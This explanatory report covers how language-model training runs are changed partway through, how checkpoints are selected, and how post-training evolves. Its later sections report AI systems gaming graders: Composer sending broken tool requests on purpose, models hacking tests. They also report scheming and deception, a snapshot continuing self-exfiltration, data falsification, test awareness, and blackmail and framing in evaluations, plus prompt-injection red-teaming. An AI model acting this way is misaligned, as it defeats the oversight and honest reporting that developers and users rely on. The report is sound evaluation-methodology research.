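At step 160,000, the team had completed one pass through Nemotron-CC, its main collection of web text, and it started the cooldown. Over 32,000 steps, it lowered the learning rate and trained on 70% of the old mixture and 30% richer material. The resulting model, Bison, did well on most tests but scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

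The cause was contamination of the training data, where a bundle of mathematics data included a file of GSM8K test questions. The team had already changed its software to drop the file, but the cluster still held an older copy of the bundle. Leaked answers normally raise a score, but these lowered it because the leaked questions had a different format from the standard test, and the model had learned to assign the standard format a very low probability.

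The second fault showed up near step 190,000. The training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, although the team hadn't changed the mixture and the loss on held-out text didn't move. The team suspected its shuffling software, which chose the next piece of data with the formula p(x) = (a·x + b) mod N, where N is the number of pieces. This formula visits every piece exactly once, but not always in a well-mixed order. With a = 3, b = 0 and N = 1,000,000, the software would pick pieces 0, 3, 6, 9 and so on, so pieces near each other in the file would reach the model together.

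The team discarded Bison and went back to step 160,000. For the second cooldown, called Mantis, it kept the learning-rate schedule but used a better shuffle and replaced the contaminated bundle with clean mathematics data. Partway through Mantis, at about step 174,000, the team added a collection of educational Python code and reduced the shares of the other rich sources to make room.

| Test | Bison (discarded) | Mantis (final) | OLMo 2 32B |
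| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 54.7 | 69.1 | 76.4 |
| MATH, harder mathematics | 10.4 | 15.3 | 12.7 |
| HumanEval, programming | 29.3 | 42.7 | 23.8 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 72.9 | 74.7 | 71.9 |
| Average of 19 tests | 63.0 | 65.2 | 63.2 |

Bison and Mantis share their first 160,000 steps, so all of these differences come from the last sixth of the run. The team changed the shuffle, the mathematics data and the code data together, so the scores can't show how much each change contributed. The late addition of Python code probably contributed a lot to the programming score. Mantis was slightly worse than Bison on a few other tests and remained behind OLMo 2 on GSM8K.

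Bison also used as much compute as Mantis. Including Bison, the team trained on about 7.5 trillion tokens and discarded the training on one in seven of them. A reviewer who compared the planned compute with the compute behind the final model would miss the discarded training.

### Why trials miss some faults

Unusual text triggers some loss spikes. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early ones to data with almost no variety, such as one token repeated for a whole sequence. But text can't be the whole explanation, because *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers replayed the same batches from different checkpoints and did not get the spikes again. A batch may trigger a spike only if the model has already become unstable. The same paper attributes "time-bomb" spikes, which appear only after prolonged training, to growth inside the model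 that looks harmless until it reaches the limits of computer arithmetic. If that is right, a short trial run can't rule them out, however large the model is.

The K2 Team's log shows that resuming from a recent checkpoint does not always fix a loss spike. Near step 199,555 of the team's largest run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Across ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and in five of those the loss spiked again within a few steps. The team got past the problem only by going back to step 196,000. Soon afterwards, it resumed from another checkpoint more than forty times before an earlier one worked.

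*K2-Horizon* also describes a rule for responding to loss spikes. Every 30 minutes, a monitor reads the latest loss values. If the loss stays above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and exceeds 1.2 at least once, the software returns to the last checkpoint before the spike. The team deliberately set no limit on retries from the same checkpoint, because repeated failures signal that an engineer should step in and decide how far to go back.

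The rule also depends on the data mixture. Partway through pretraining, the K2 Team switched to a new mixture, and the average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10 over the first 100 steps. It was still 0.98 at the end of pretraining. With the old thresholds, the first condition would have been true nearly all the time, so brief jumps that were meant to be ignored would have triggered the monitor. A developer who changes the data may also have to change the safety rules tuned to the old mixture.

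The K2 Team rolled this run back past its latest checkpoint 40 times, and 35 of those rollbacks followed spikes. Using its method of counting, the team found 267 separate spikes in the first part of pretraining. It later discarded the stretches containing 184 of them, so an outsider who saw only the history of the final weights would have counted 83.

The public runs show no clear link between a model's size and its stability. The K2 Team rolled back its 7-billion-weight model 43 times and its 32-billion-weight model 13 times over the same number of steps. *Apertus* (2025) reports no major spikes in an open 70-billion-weight model.

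Some numerical faults don't show up in the loss, so a stopping rule based only on the loss would miss them. Foreman and colleagues trained a model for more than 17,000 steps with a loss curve that looked reasonable, while its score on a simple science test stayed at the level of random guessing. The weights were stored in a 16-bit format, in which numbers near 1.0 are about 0.008 apart. The updates to one group of weights were about 500 times smaller than that, so the computer rounded them all to zero and those weights never changed. The team switched to a 32-bit format and concluded that it should test the model's abilities regularly during a run.

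### Planned and unplanned data changes

Changing the data during a run can be part of the plan. Many teams plan a curriculum, a schedule for changing the data mixture as training advances. They usually start with broad web text and move to more mathematics, code and carefully selected material towards the end, often while the learning rate falls. Forgetting to make a planned switch is therefore a departure from the plan.

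Arcee AI's Trinity Large has 400 billion weights, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. Sirovatka and colleagues report that its training data came in three phases of 13, 4 and 3 trillion tokens, with more code, mathematics and science in the later phases. A reviewer could check such a plan phase by phase. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues drew the 100-billion-token mid-training mixture from a pool of about 2.2 trillion tokens and developed a new method for removing test questions from it. The Marin team learned from a bad experience how much removing test questions matters.

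A plan may fix when the data mixture will change but not what the new mixture will contain. *MiniLingua* (2025), which trained a small model for European languages, compared mixtures for the final tenth of training in preliminary experiments and chose one with 30% high-quality data. The loss dropped sharply after the switch, mainly because better-written text is easier to predict. A fall in loss after a change of mixture is therefore hard to interpret.

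The K2 Team seems to have revised its data mixture during pretraining rather than followed a planned curriculum. Its largest model trained on one mixture for 7.05 trillion tokens, or 47% of pretraining, and then on another for 8.05 trillion. The second mixture contained more web text and replaced some source code with worked reasoning about code. The team kept the weights, cleared the optimizer's memory and raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. Its scaling experiments may explain the switch. The team forecast that the mixture that did best in tests on 1.5-billion-weight models would be the worst of three at 32 billion weights. But the forecast gap between the best and worst was only about two points on an average of several tests, so the choice of mixture may have mattered less than the change in ranking suggests.

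### Marin 8B: a plan to adapt

The Marin team went furthest in changing its recipe during pretraining, with its 8-billion-parameter model. It didn't know the best recipe, so it started with what it had and intended to add new data and techniques as they became available. It called this the "Tootsie Roll" process, after a sweet whose makers mix a little of the previous day's batch into each new one. In its retrospective, the team divides the run into five phases and says it planned none of them in advance.

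| Phase | Trillion tokens | Main changes | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kestrel | 0–2.7 | None: the run starts, mostly on a web dataset called DCLM | Best public dataset at the time |
| Ocelot | 2.7–3.78 | Batch tripled, learning rate raised, new schedule | Larger hardware became available |
| Jellyfish | 3.78–4.78 | First cooldown, with richer data | The team was running out of DCLM |
| Phoenix | 4.78–11.1 | Learning rate raised again, switch to Nemotron-CC | The team had more time |
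| Starling | 11.1–12.75 | Second and deeper cooldown, larger batch | The team was running out of time |

The reasons in the last column are mostly practical. After Jellyfish, the team had a usable model that scored 65.3 on the MMLU knowledge test. The final model, trained on about 2.7 times as many tokens, scored 67.6, slightly ahead of Llama 3.1 8B at 66.4.

Some changes came from experiments that the team ran alongside the main run. In one series, the team gave the partly trained model short cooldowns on different data mixtures. Adding only sources usually considered high quality, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, improved the loss on similar text but made the model worse at tasks. The best mixture was 70% original data, 15% high-quality text and 15% FLAN, a collection of example tasks. Other side experiments showed that the loss crept up at very low learning rates because the weights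 of the model's output layer were growing out of control. A small penalty on those weights fixed the problem, and the team used it in the last phase.

Other changes corrected mistakes. During Ocelot, the team noticed that it had been using Llama 2's settings for encoding each token's position and switched to Llama 3's. The team reports that the changes caused no major trouble, and it recommends changing the plan during a run. But this is the team's own assessment, and it did not do a second run with a fixed plan for comparison.

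A reviewer could have approved very little of this in advance. The model's size and architecture stayed the same, apart from the position settings, but the data, batch size, schedule and length all changed for reasons that arose after the run began.

### Changes to a stable run

Sirovatka and colleagues changed Trinity Large's training run even though it had no loss spikes. After 4.9 trillion tokens, they raised the batch from about 101 million to 134 million tokens per step to make better use of the hardware. They also upgraded PyTorch, the software library underneath the training code, which made training about 5% faster.

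The most interesting change was to how documents reached the model. The software filled each training sequence from a stream of documents, and long documents spilled over into the following sequences, so parts of one document could turn up in batch after batch. During the run, the team developed a buffer that keeps thousands of documents open and picks among them at random. In small experiments, it cut an important measure of uneven batches by 46%. The team added the buffer to the live run instead of waiting for its next model. It went in just before the third phase, which covered about 2.55 trillion tokens, or 15% of the training. The measure then fell by a factor of 4.2, though the data changed at the same time and may account for part of the fall.

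This change would not have violated a plan that listed percentages, because the sources and their shares stayed as planned and only the order in which the model saw the text changed. But Marin 32B's second cooldown suggests that order can affect the result.

The record of "zero loss spikes" refers only to the completed runs. Trinity Large's initial runs were unstable, and the team fixed this by changing how the model distributes tokens among its experts before starting the spike-free run.

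Training of Apertus, the 70-billion-weight model, was similarly stable, and its developers also changed the data mixture and the batch size during the run. They experimented with 8-bit numbers in the later stages to speed up the calculations. Stability removes one reason to change a run, but developers may still want to make it faster or try new ideas.

### When the run ends

Whether a team can change the length of a run after it starts depends partly on the learning-rate schedule. A cosine schedule reaches its lowest rate at the end of training, so the team has to choose the end point in advance. If the team instead holds the rate steady until a final decline, it can keep training for as long as it has data and processors. Marin lists this flexibility as one advantage of the schedule it used at the start of its 8-billion-parameter run.

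The schedule of the 32-billion-weight run was similarly open. The original settings assigned 40% of the steps to lowering the learning rate, but the decline took about 17%. When the team restarted with QK-Norm, it set the next cycle to end at step 1,000,000,000, which in practice set no limit. The steady phase ended under a data rule, after one full pass through Nemotron-CC.

Runs can also end early. Arcee's partners prepared a mixture of 20 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, but the team trained on 17 trillion, keeping the three phases in the planned proportions. Arcee mentions limited time and compute as a general constraint on the project.

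*MiniLingua*'s developers kept the length of the run unchanged but cut the learning rate to a fifth of its value after 40,000 steps at a constant rate, because improvement was slowing down. A plan could state this cut as a rule, but only if it defined how little improvement counts as slow.

### What the logs suggest about closed laboratories

These are large runs by academic standards. At roughly six operations per active weight per token, Marin 32B's final model took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, Trinity Large about 1.3 × 10²⁴ and the largest K2-Horizon model about 2.1 × 10²⁴ in pretraining. The leading companies' runs are probably larger, but they don't publish comparable logs.

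The findings on hardware almost certainly apply to frontier runs too. Runs with more processors have more failures, and Meta's figures come from a run on about 16,000 GPUs. Any plan for a frontier run has to allow for frequent restarts.

Loss spikes are harder to extrapolate to frontier runs, because larger public runs are not consistently more or less stable than smaller ones. A leading company can afford longer trials and more specialists, and it probably would not have made the Marin team's mistake of leaving out a protection that others had already recommended. But the K2 Team chose its settings through careful small-scale tests and still needed 40 rollbacks. It seems safe to assume that frontier developers sometimes repair runs by hand, but we can't tell from these logs how often.

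Large companies have at least as much reason to change data during a run, because a run takes weeks or months and researchers keep finding better data and methods during that time. But a failed experiment on a frontier run wastes far more money than one on Marin 32B, so large companies may test a change more thoroughly outside the main run before adopting it, or save it for the next model.

The published logs are also a biased sample, because most come from runs that ended in a model worth releasing. They probably understate how often runs fail completely. They may overstate how often teams improvise, since a team like Marin's treats adaptation as part of its method and documents it with some pride.

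These logs are good evidence that developers can change a pretraining run partway through and still get a working model. All the changes had to do with stability, speed, data, hardware or test scores. No team in the logs altered pretraining because of something it had found about dangerous abilities or behaviour. The K2 Team, for example, places its safety checks after post-training, at the end of development.

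## How much depends on which checkpoint is chosen?

By the end of training, a developer has a long series of saved checkpoints and has to choose one of them, or a blend of several, as the final model. The choice among checkpoints saved close together probably matters little for ability, but it can matter much more for behaviour, because post-training sometimes changes how a model acts within a short time. The choice also affects test results, because a checkpoint picked for doing well on one safety test will on average do worse on the next.

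### What teams do with saved checkpoints

Teams resume from checkpoints after crashes and roll back to them when something goes wrong, as Marin did when it abandoned its first cooldown. They also branch, training several continuations from the same checkpoint. *MergeMix* (2026) uses branches to choose a data mixture. The team trained a separate branch on each of four kinds of data, then averaged the branches' weights in many proportions and tested the blends. Averaging takes almost no compute compared with training, so the team could search for a good mixture without a full training run for each candidate.

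At the end of a run, a team picks one checkpoint or merges several, and there may be many to choose from. *PragReST* (2026), which used RL to teach models to understand implied meaning, saved a checkpoint after every update.

### Merging, step by step

To merge checkpoints, a team takes several with the same architecture and averages them weight by weight, giving each checkpoint a share of the average. If one weight was 0.50, 0.54 and 0.49 in three successive checkpoints, equal shares give 0.51, while shares of one sixth, one third and one half, which favour the latest checkpoint, give 0.508. Software does this for billions of weights, without any further training.

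*WSM* (2025) gives two explanations for why merging checkpoints helps. First, each training step moves the weights partly in a useful direction and partly at random, and averaging cancels some of the randomness. Second, merging has roughly the same effect as lowering the learning rate. Suppose training changed the weights by d₁ between checkpoints A and B, and by d₂ between B and C. Then B = A + d₁ and C = A + d₁ + d₂, so the equal average of the three is A + ⅔d₁ + ⅓d₂. Later changes count less, as if the team had lowered the learning rate in steps. This is an approximation, because training at a lower rate would have taken the weights along a slightly different path.

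The idea of averaging checkpoints from one run goes back to a 1992 paper by Polyak and Juditsky. *WSM* cites Meta's Llama 3 and a DeepSeek model as evidence that it works at industrial scale. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging the last six checkpoints of pretraining, spaced 25 steps (about 1.6 billion tokens) apart, with larger shares for the later ones. The result became the released base model, and the team reports that merges of this kind were consistently stronger than any single checkpoint in the window.

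Other developers found less benefit from merging checkpoints. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA describes merging throughout a run of 25 trillion tokens, mainly to see how good the model would be if training ended then. Developers normally find this out with a side run in which they lower the learning rate. The advantage of merging disappeared as the main run's learning rate fell, though NVIDIA still used a merge as its final base model. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that several merges tried after training gave a trade-off and no decisive gain, so the developers kept the single checkpoint from step 1,056,000.

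All of these developers publish technical accounts of their models. Closed laboratories probably merge checkpoints too, since merging takes little compute. This is awkward for a reviewer because a merged model's weights never existed during the run, so every test made during training was a test of a closely related model.

### Why the best result is too good

Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints that all misbehave in exactly 2% of conversations. The developer doesn't know this and tests each one on about 780 conversations. The standard error of each measured rate is then 0.5 percentage points, so about two thirds of the measurements should fall between 1.5% and 2.5%. The developer releases the checkpoint with the lowest measured rate.

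Consider a developer that tests ten checkpoints, each of which misbehaves 2% of the time, and releases the one with the lowest measured rate. The lowest of ten independent measurements is on average 1.54 standard errors below the true value. With a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, the developer would report a rate of about 1.2% (2 − 1.54 × 0.5 = 1.23) for a model that misbehaves 2% of the time, even though every measurement was honest. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives the choice of the best-performing machine-learning model as a typical case.

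The table shows how the distortion depends on the number of checkpoints and the size of the test, assuming the true rate is always 2%.

| Checkpoints tested | Conversations per checkpoint | Standard error (points) | Average lowest rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 780 | 0.5 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 780 | 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 780 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| 30 | 780 | 0.5 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 3,100 | 0.25 | 1.6% |

Real checkpoints do differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case, which in simplified form is

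overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ depends only on the number of candidates (1.54 for ten). Suppose the ten true rates have a standard deviation of 0.5 points around 2%, the same size as the measurement error. Then σ is 0.71 and h² is one half. The lowest measured rate averages 0.9%, but the true rate of that checkpoint averages about 1.5%, so only half of the apparent improvement over 2% is real.

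*Valuing Winners* (2026) found that the bias is largest when samples are small, measurements are noisy and the candidates are nearly tied. Late checkpoints from one run are often nearly tied, and serious misbehaviour is so rare that even a large test catches few cases. Choosing a checkpoint by its safety test results is therefore probably close to the worst case for this bias.

A pass mark creates a similar problem. If the limit is 2% and a checkpoint's true misbehavior rate is 2.5%, it will pass 16% of the time when the standard error is 0.5 percentage points. Its measured rate in those passing tests averages about 1.7%. If a developer independently tests ten such checkpoints, the chance that at least one passes is 82%.

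### A fresh test

The developer can correct for this by testing the chosen checkpoint again on conversations that weren't used to choose it. The luck that made it look best doesn't carry over to new conversations, so in the first example the new measurement averages 2%. The retest adds only 780 conversations to the 7,800 already run.

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures how much a checkpoint's score is inflated when the same questions are used to choose it and to score it. The researchers split a pool of test questions in half, chose a checkpoint using one half, and scored it on both. The difference between the two scores is the part of the apparent gain that does not extend to unseen questions. In one experiment, they also fixed all checkpoint choices before running the independent test. If a developer has a limited supply of test questions,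 splitting them makes the scores less precise. Halving the number of questions raises a standard error of 0.5 points to 0.71.

A fresh test should use new prompts. Rerunning the old prompts removes the luck in how the model happened to answer, but some checkpoints also score higher because the test happened to include prompts that suited them.

Statistical corrections can help if no new prompts are available. Zrnic and Fithian propose one that works even when the candidates' errors are related, as they are for neighbouring checkpoints tested on the same questions. But *Valuing Winners* found that some corrections make the winner look worse than it is. For a safety decision, a fresh test seems simpler and easier to explain. But it works only once, because if the developer drops the checkpoint after a bad result and moves on to the runner-up, the test has become part of the selection.

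### When a test becomes a training signal

Choosing once among ten checkpoints is a very weak form of training, because it can only select the best behaviour the run has already produced. The choice adds at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information to the model, whereas RL graded by the same test could use the scores of thousands of attempts.

Repeatedly selecting checkpoints and training from them can change a model much more than selecting once. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* uses an equation from animal breeding, R = h²S, where S is how far the selected candidate's measured score lies above the average, h² is the fraction of that lead that is real, and R is the real improvement. One round of selection changes a herd only a little, but a breeder who starts each generation from the last winners can change it greatly. In the same way, if a team continues training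 from each round's winner, the test shapes the model even though no test question appears in the training data.

Test results can also shape the model through the staff who train it. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic's experts tested versions throughout the later stages of training and passed their findings to the training team, which then improved the next versions, according to the company's *System Card* (2025). This is a good way to fix faults, but after several rounds, a good score on the same tests partly reflects the team's fixes to those particular faults.

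About 150,000 published transcripts from one of Anthropic's safety experiments had ended up in Opus 4's pretraining data, and an early checkpoint sometimes behaved as if it were the fictional AI in them. To correct this, Anthropic trained the model on prompts from that experiment, with answers based on the behaviour of an older Claude model. It concluded that it could no longer rely on tests related to the experiment for Opus 4.

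Some models behave well in a test partly because they recognise it as a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in simulated coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If checkpoints of one model also differ in this awareness, a developer who picks the one with the lowest misbehaviour rate may end up with the one that is best at spotting tests. It is unclear whether this happens in practice.

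One safeguard is to choose the checkpoint with one test and report results on another. *PragReST* selects its checkpoint using its training reward, computed on new examples, and keeps the benchmarks it reports out of the selection. OpenAI built several of Astra's alignment tests after training had finished, so those tests can't have influenced the weights, though they could still influence a choice between finished versions.

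### Which snapshots the system cards report on

The Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic's report on the tests it ran on the model, is unusually open about earlier versions, called snapshots. Anthropic tested several snapshots that had its normal safety training, several "helpful-only" ones without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and the final release candidates. Some snapshots were strongest in weapons-related tests and others in hacking or autonomous work. For its decision on safeguards, Anthropic compiled the scores from all the snapshots into one report for its chief executive and board.

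Counting the highest dangerous-capability score among many snapshots is also a form of selection, but here luck makes the model look more dangerous than it is. That is the safer mistake, and a reviewer could reasonably ask for the same practice elsewhere.

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, to examine an early snapshot. Apollo found that it schemed and deceived more than any other frontier model it had studied and recommended against deploying it "either internally or externally". Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It attributes most of the problem to the snapshot's willingness to obey almost any harmful instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer uses to set up the model for a task. Early snapshots nearly always complied when a system prompt told them to help sell sham medical products.

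While looking for the cause, Anthropic staff discovered that they had accidentally left out of training the only dataset with examples of harmful system prompts. Anthropic doesn't believe the omission was the sole cause and says that several different changes to the training were necessary. After these changes, the final model complied with the sham-medicine prompts about as rarely as earlier Claude models had.

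Apollo did not rerun its tests on the final model, as Anthropic openly states. Based on similar scenarios in its own automated audits, Anthropic says the final model behaves roughly like other models in use. A commenter in *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, liked the card overall but found it strange that the company hadn't hired Apollo again, though they thought far worse of companies that don't admit such risks at all. The criticism seems fair. Apollo's original result suggests another reason to repeat the tests, because a fault that glaring may keep testers from finding subtler ones.

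Cards from 2026 also mix results from different versions. When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for signs that it was hiding dangerous abilities, it drew 1,000 test transcripts from a mixture that included two partly trained snapshots and the final one, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Pooling makes sense for checking whether the training run ever produced this behaviour, but it is less useful for estimating how often the released model does it.

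The Astra card describes the model Apollo tested as a "near-final, representative version". Apollo had three days to test it. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, tested a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint". Its attacks, which hid instructions in material that the model reads, succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first launched.

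### How far a result carries

In Opus 4, some behaviour changed completely between an early snapshot and release, but some persisted. When a test scenario made it appear that the model had already started copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic noticed this but added countermeasures only very late in training, and the behaviour was still largely present in the final model. Applying an early result, good or bad, to the released model therefore requires knowing what training came in between and whether it affected the behaviour in question.

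Developers sometimes argue explicitly that test results carry over between checkpoints that share a base model. *Scope of testing*, an unofficial copy of part of OpenAI's card for its o1 model, says the company tested a near-final checkpoint, then made small improvements in how the model followed instructions and formats, and judged that the earlier results still applied because the base model was the same. That may well have been right. But the worst problem in early versions of Opus 4 was that they followed instructions too readily, and that problem appeared and went away while the base model stayed the same. Reviewers therefore shouldn't accept a change without scrutiny just because it affects only instruction following.

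Rare behaviour is the hardest to recheck. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. A quick check of 100 runs on the released version would most likely find no falsification, even if the rate had doubled. Apollo also considers low rates like this weak evidence about Astra, because its testing time was short and the model often realised it was being tested.

### What a plan could fix

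A team can't know before a run which checkpoint it will choose, but its plan can fix the rule for choosing. *PragReST*, for example, scores every checkpoint on the same held-out examples and takes the highest-scoring one. The plan should also specify which tests the team will use to choose a checkpoint, which it will use to report results, and whether it may merge checkpoints after testing them.

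*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil language model whose team wrote its rule for choosing a checkpoint before the trial runs. A checkpoint was eligible only if its translation scores stayed within one point of an earlier version's, it used tools at least as well as that version, and it passed a set of questions about its identity and about users in crisis. The team would then choose the earliest eligible checkpoint within two points of the best chat score.

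No checkpoint was eligible. Those from steps 700 to 1,029 failed only one item, in which the model agreed with a user's false claim that it had earlier called itself Gemma, a Google model. The team waived that item and chose step 700, with the first author making the final decision after a manual review gave mixed results. The team lists the failure as a fault of the released model and keeps an appendix of every departure from its plan. The waived item is trivial, but the same thing could happen with a serious one, so a plan for a frontier model should say who may waive a criterion and what happens when no candidate qualifies.

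The plan could also require a record of the rejected candidates. The German and English model's developers published a table of the merges they did not use. Even the number of candidates is useful by itself. A reader who sees a misbehaviour rate of 1.2% with a standard error of 0.5 points has little reason to worry that the true rate exceeds a limit of 2%. If the reader also knows that 1.2% was the lowest rate among ten candidates, the true rate could well be 2%.

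## How is post-training revised, and when does it end?

A plan can fix much less about post-training than about pretraining. A team plans a first sequence of stages, but changes the tasks, the graders and the balance between them as results come in. Post-training has no natural end point, and usually stops because the team runs out of time or processors. The team may resume post-training the same model after release, or build its next model from the same pretrained base.

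### One pipeline, step by step

Ettinger and colleagues give the fullest public account of post-training. It covers Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of the 32-billion-weight model, which was post-trained in three stages: worked examples, preferences and RL.

The team began with about 2.25 million examples, each a question with a full answer, on mathematics, programming, science, safety and everyday conversation. Open models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote many of the answers. To choose the mixture, the team trained a series of trial models. Each learned from the same 100,000 examples, plus up to 100,000 from one extra source. Adding examples about following precise instructions raised the score on a test of that skill from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered the score on a programming test from 35.4 to 25.0. Nearly every source helped on some test, so the best mixture depended on which scores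 the team cared about. The trials used an internal version of the previous generation, OLMo 2, so the team had to assume that the results would carry over.

The next stage used 200,000 pairs of answers. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights wrote the better answer in each pair, and one with 0.6 billion wrote the worse one. The training method raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. When the team trained a 7-billion-weight development model on the better answers alone, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When it trained the same model on the pairs instead, the score rose to 72.9. Approving the text without the method would therefore have allowed either result.

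For RL, the team collected about 105,000 tasks in four areas, each with its own grader. In mathematics, a program compared the model's answer with the correct one. In programming, the grader ran the code against tests. For instruction-following, it checked each constraint in the request, and for general conversation another language model gave a score between 0 and 1. Before the final run, the team trained on single sources for 500 to 1,000 steps to see which test scores improved, and periodically tried the whole mixture. The final mixture had roughly equal amounts from each area. The team also halved the number of tasks in eight categories that were especially hard for the model.

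The team even chose the number of stages by experiment. On the smaller model, going straight from worked examples to RL gave an average score of 71.9, compared with 74.1 when the team kept the preference stage. These trials were slow and expensive, so the team worked out the RL mixture on the 7-billion-weight model and reused it for the larger one.

Meta was already repeating such stages in 2023. It trained five successive versions of Llama 2's chat model on people's preferences between answers, as new batches of judgements arrived each week. Llama 3 went through six rounds, according to Meta's report, and in each the team collected new preferences and sampled new examples from the latest version. A plan written before the first round couldn't have included the data for the sixth, because the model that produced some of it didn't exist yet.

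### Why the task list keeps changing

In RL, a model learns only from tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. In the method that the Olmo team used, the model attempts each task several times. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its score minus the average score of the group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If the model solves a task in two out of eight attempts, the average score is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

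Hard tasks therefore need many attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, eight attempts all fail 85% of the time, but 64 attempts all fail only 27% of the time. Barber and Denain, writing for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at leading laboratories, smaller developers and companies that build RL environments. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, which fits this calculation.

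A task also stops being useful once the model has mastered it. The interviews suggest that a developer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, and that tasks the model always failed at the start become learnable later. Before RL began on the smaller Olmo 3 Think, the team discarded tasks that the model solved in more than five of eight attempts. For the larger model, the software drew tasks during the run until it had filled each batch with ones that the model solved in only some attempts.

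A team can fix the pool of tasks and the rule for drawing from it, and still not know which tasks the model will learn from, because that depends on what the model can do at each step. A reviewer could check that the team followed the rule, but couldn't calculate the effective mixture of tasks in advance.

The pool of tasks also grows. Barber and Denain's interviewees said mathematics and programming tasks came first. They said mathematics may now be shrinking, while demand is growing for office tasks such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each. Suppliers often have contracts worth six or seven figures per quarter, so new tasks probably arrive throughout a model's development.

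Changing the mix of training tasks can affect skills other than the one the change targets. When the Olmo team trained only on instruction-following tasks, the model improved at those but got worse at conversation. Training on all four areas together avoided this. The model trained on the mixture scored lower on the training tasks than models trained on one area, but did about as well or better on separate tests. Ettinger and colleagues think the mixture may have kept the model from over-optimising for any one grader.

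### When the model exploits the grader

A model can often get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described a programming task in a folder that still contains the project's later history, so the model can look up a person's repair instead of finding the fault itself. Interviewees consistently named resistance to this kind of cheating as the most important quality of an environment, even though models have become less prone to it over the past year. One said that it takes a great many iterations to make a grader robust.

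The clearest published repairs come from Cursor, which makes a code editor and trains its own model, Composer, partly on how people respond to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes two loopholes. In one, the training software used to discard any example in which Composer sent an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files or running commands. Composer learned to send broken requests on purpose when it was likely to fail.

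For example, suppose that a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of solving a task. A real attempt then has an expected score of −0.6 (0.2 − 0.8). A broken request scores 0 because the software discards the example, so it is the better choice. Cursor closed this loophole by counting broken requests as failures.

The other loophole was harder to see. Part of the score came from Composer's edits to a user's code, and Composer wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. It began to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Some of these questions were useful, so there was no single bad action to forbid, but the share of conversations with an edit was on course to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the scoring.

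Fixing the exact graders in the plan would be a bad rule, because the team would have to either keep training with a grader it knew was faulty or break the plan. But a new grader changes what the model learns, so a reviewer has good reason to want a record of each repair. The size of a repair is a poor guide to its effect, and each of these two changes probably took only a few lines of code.

### A prompt that changed what the model learned

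In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking on programming tests can lead models to misbehave in other ways. They trained models with RL on programming environments with exploitable graders, and gave the models hints about the exploits. Models that learned to cheat also began pretending to share their developers' aims, sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals.

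The most reliable remedy was to change the instructions the model saw during training so that they presented reward hacking as acceptable in that setting. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. The model still cheated, but the wider bad behaviour didn't follow. A likely explanation is that the model has already learned from pretraining text to associate cheating with bad character. If the instructions allow the exploit, using it is no longer a sign of bad character, so training is less likely to strengthen the other bad traits the model associates with cheating.

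In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) independently repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. They made the tests for 103 programming problems wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing the expected answers directly into the code. Training took only 24 steps, and by the end the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time.

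The researchers then put the models in situations unrelated to programming. In one, a model working as a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. In another, it could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would detect misbehaviour. Models that had learned to cheat behaved clearly worse than models trained on a repaired version of the environment, but those that had learned to cheat under the changed instructions scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

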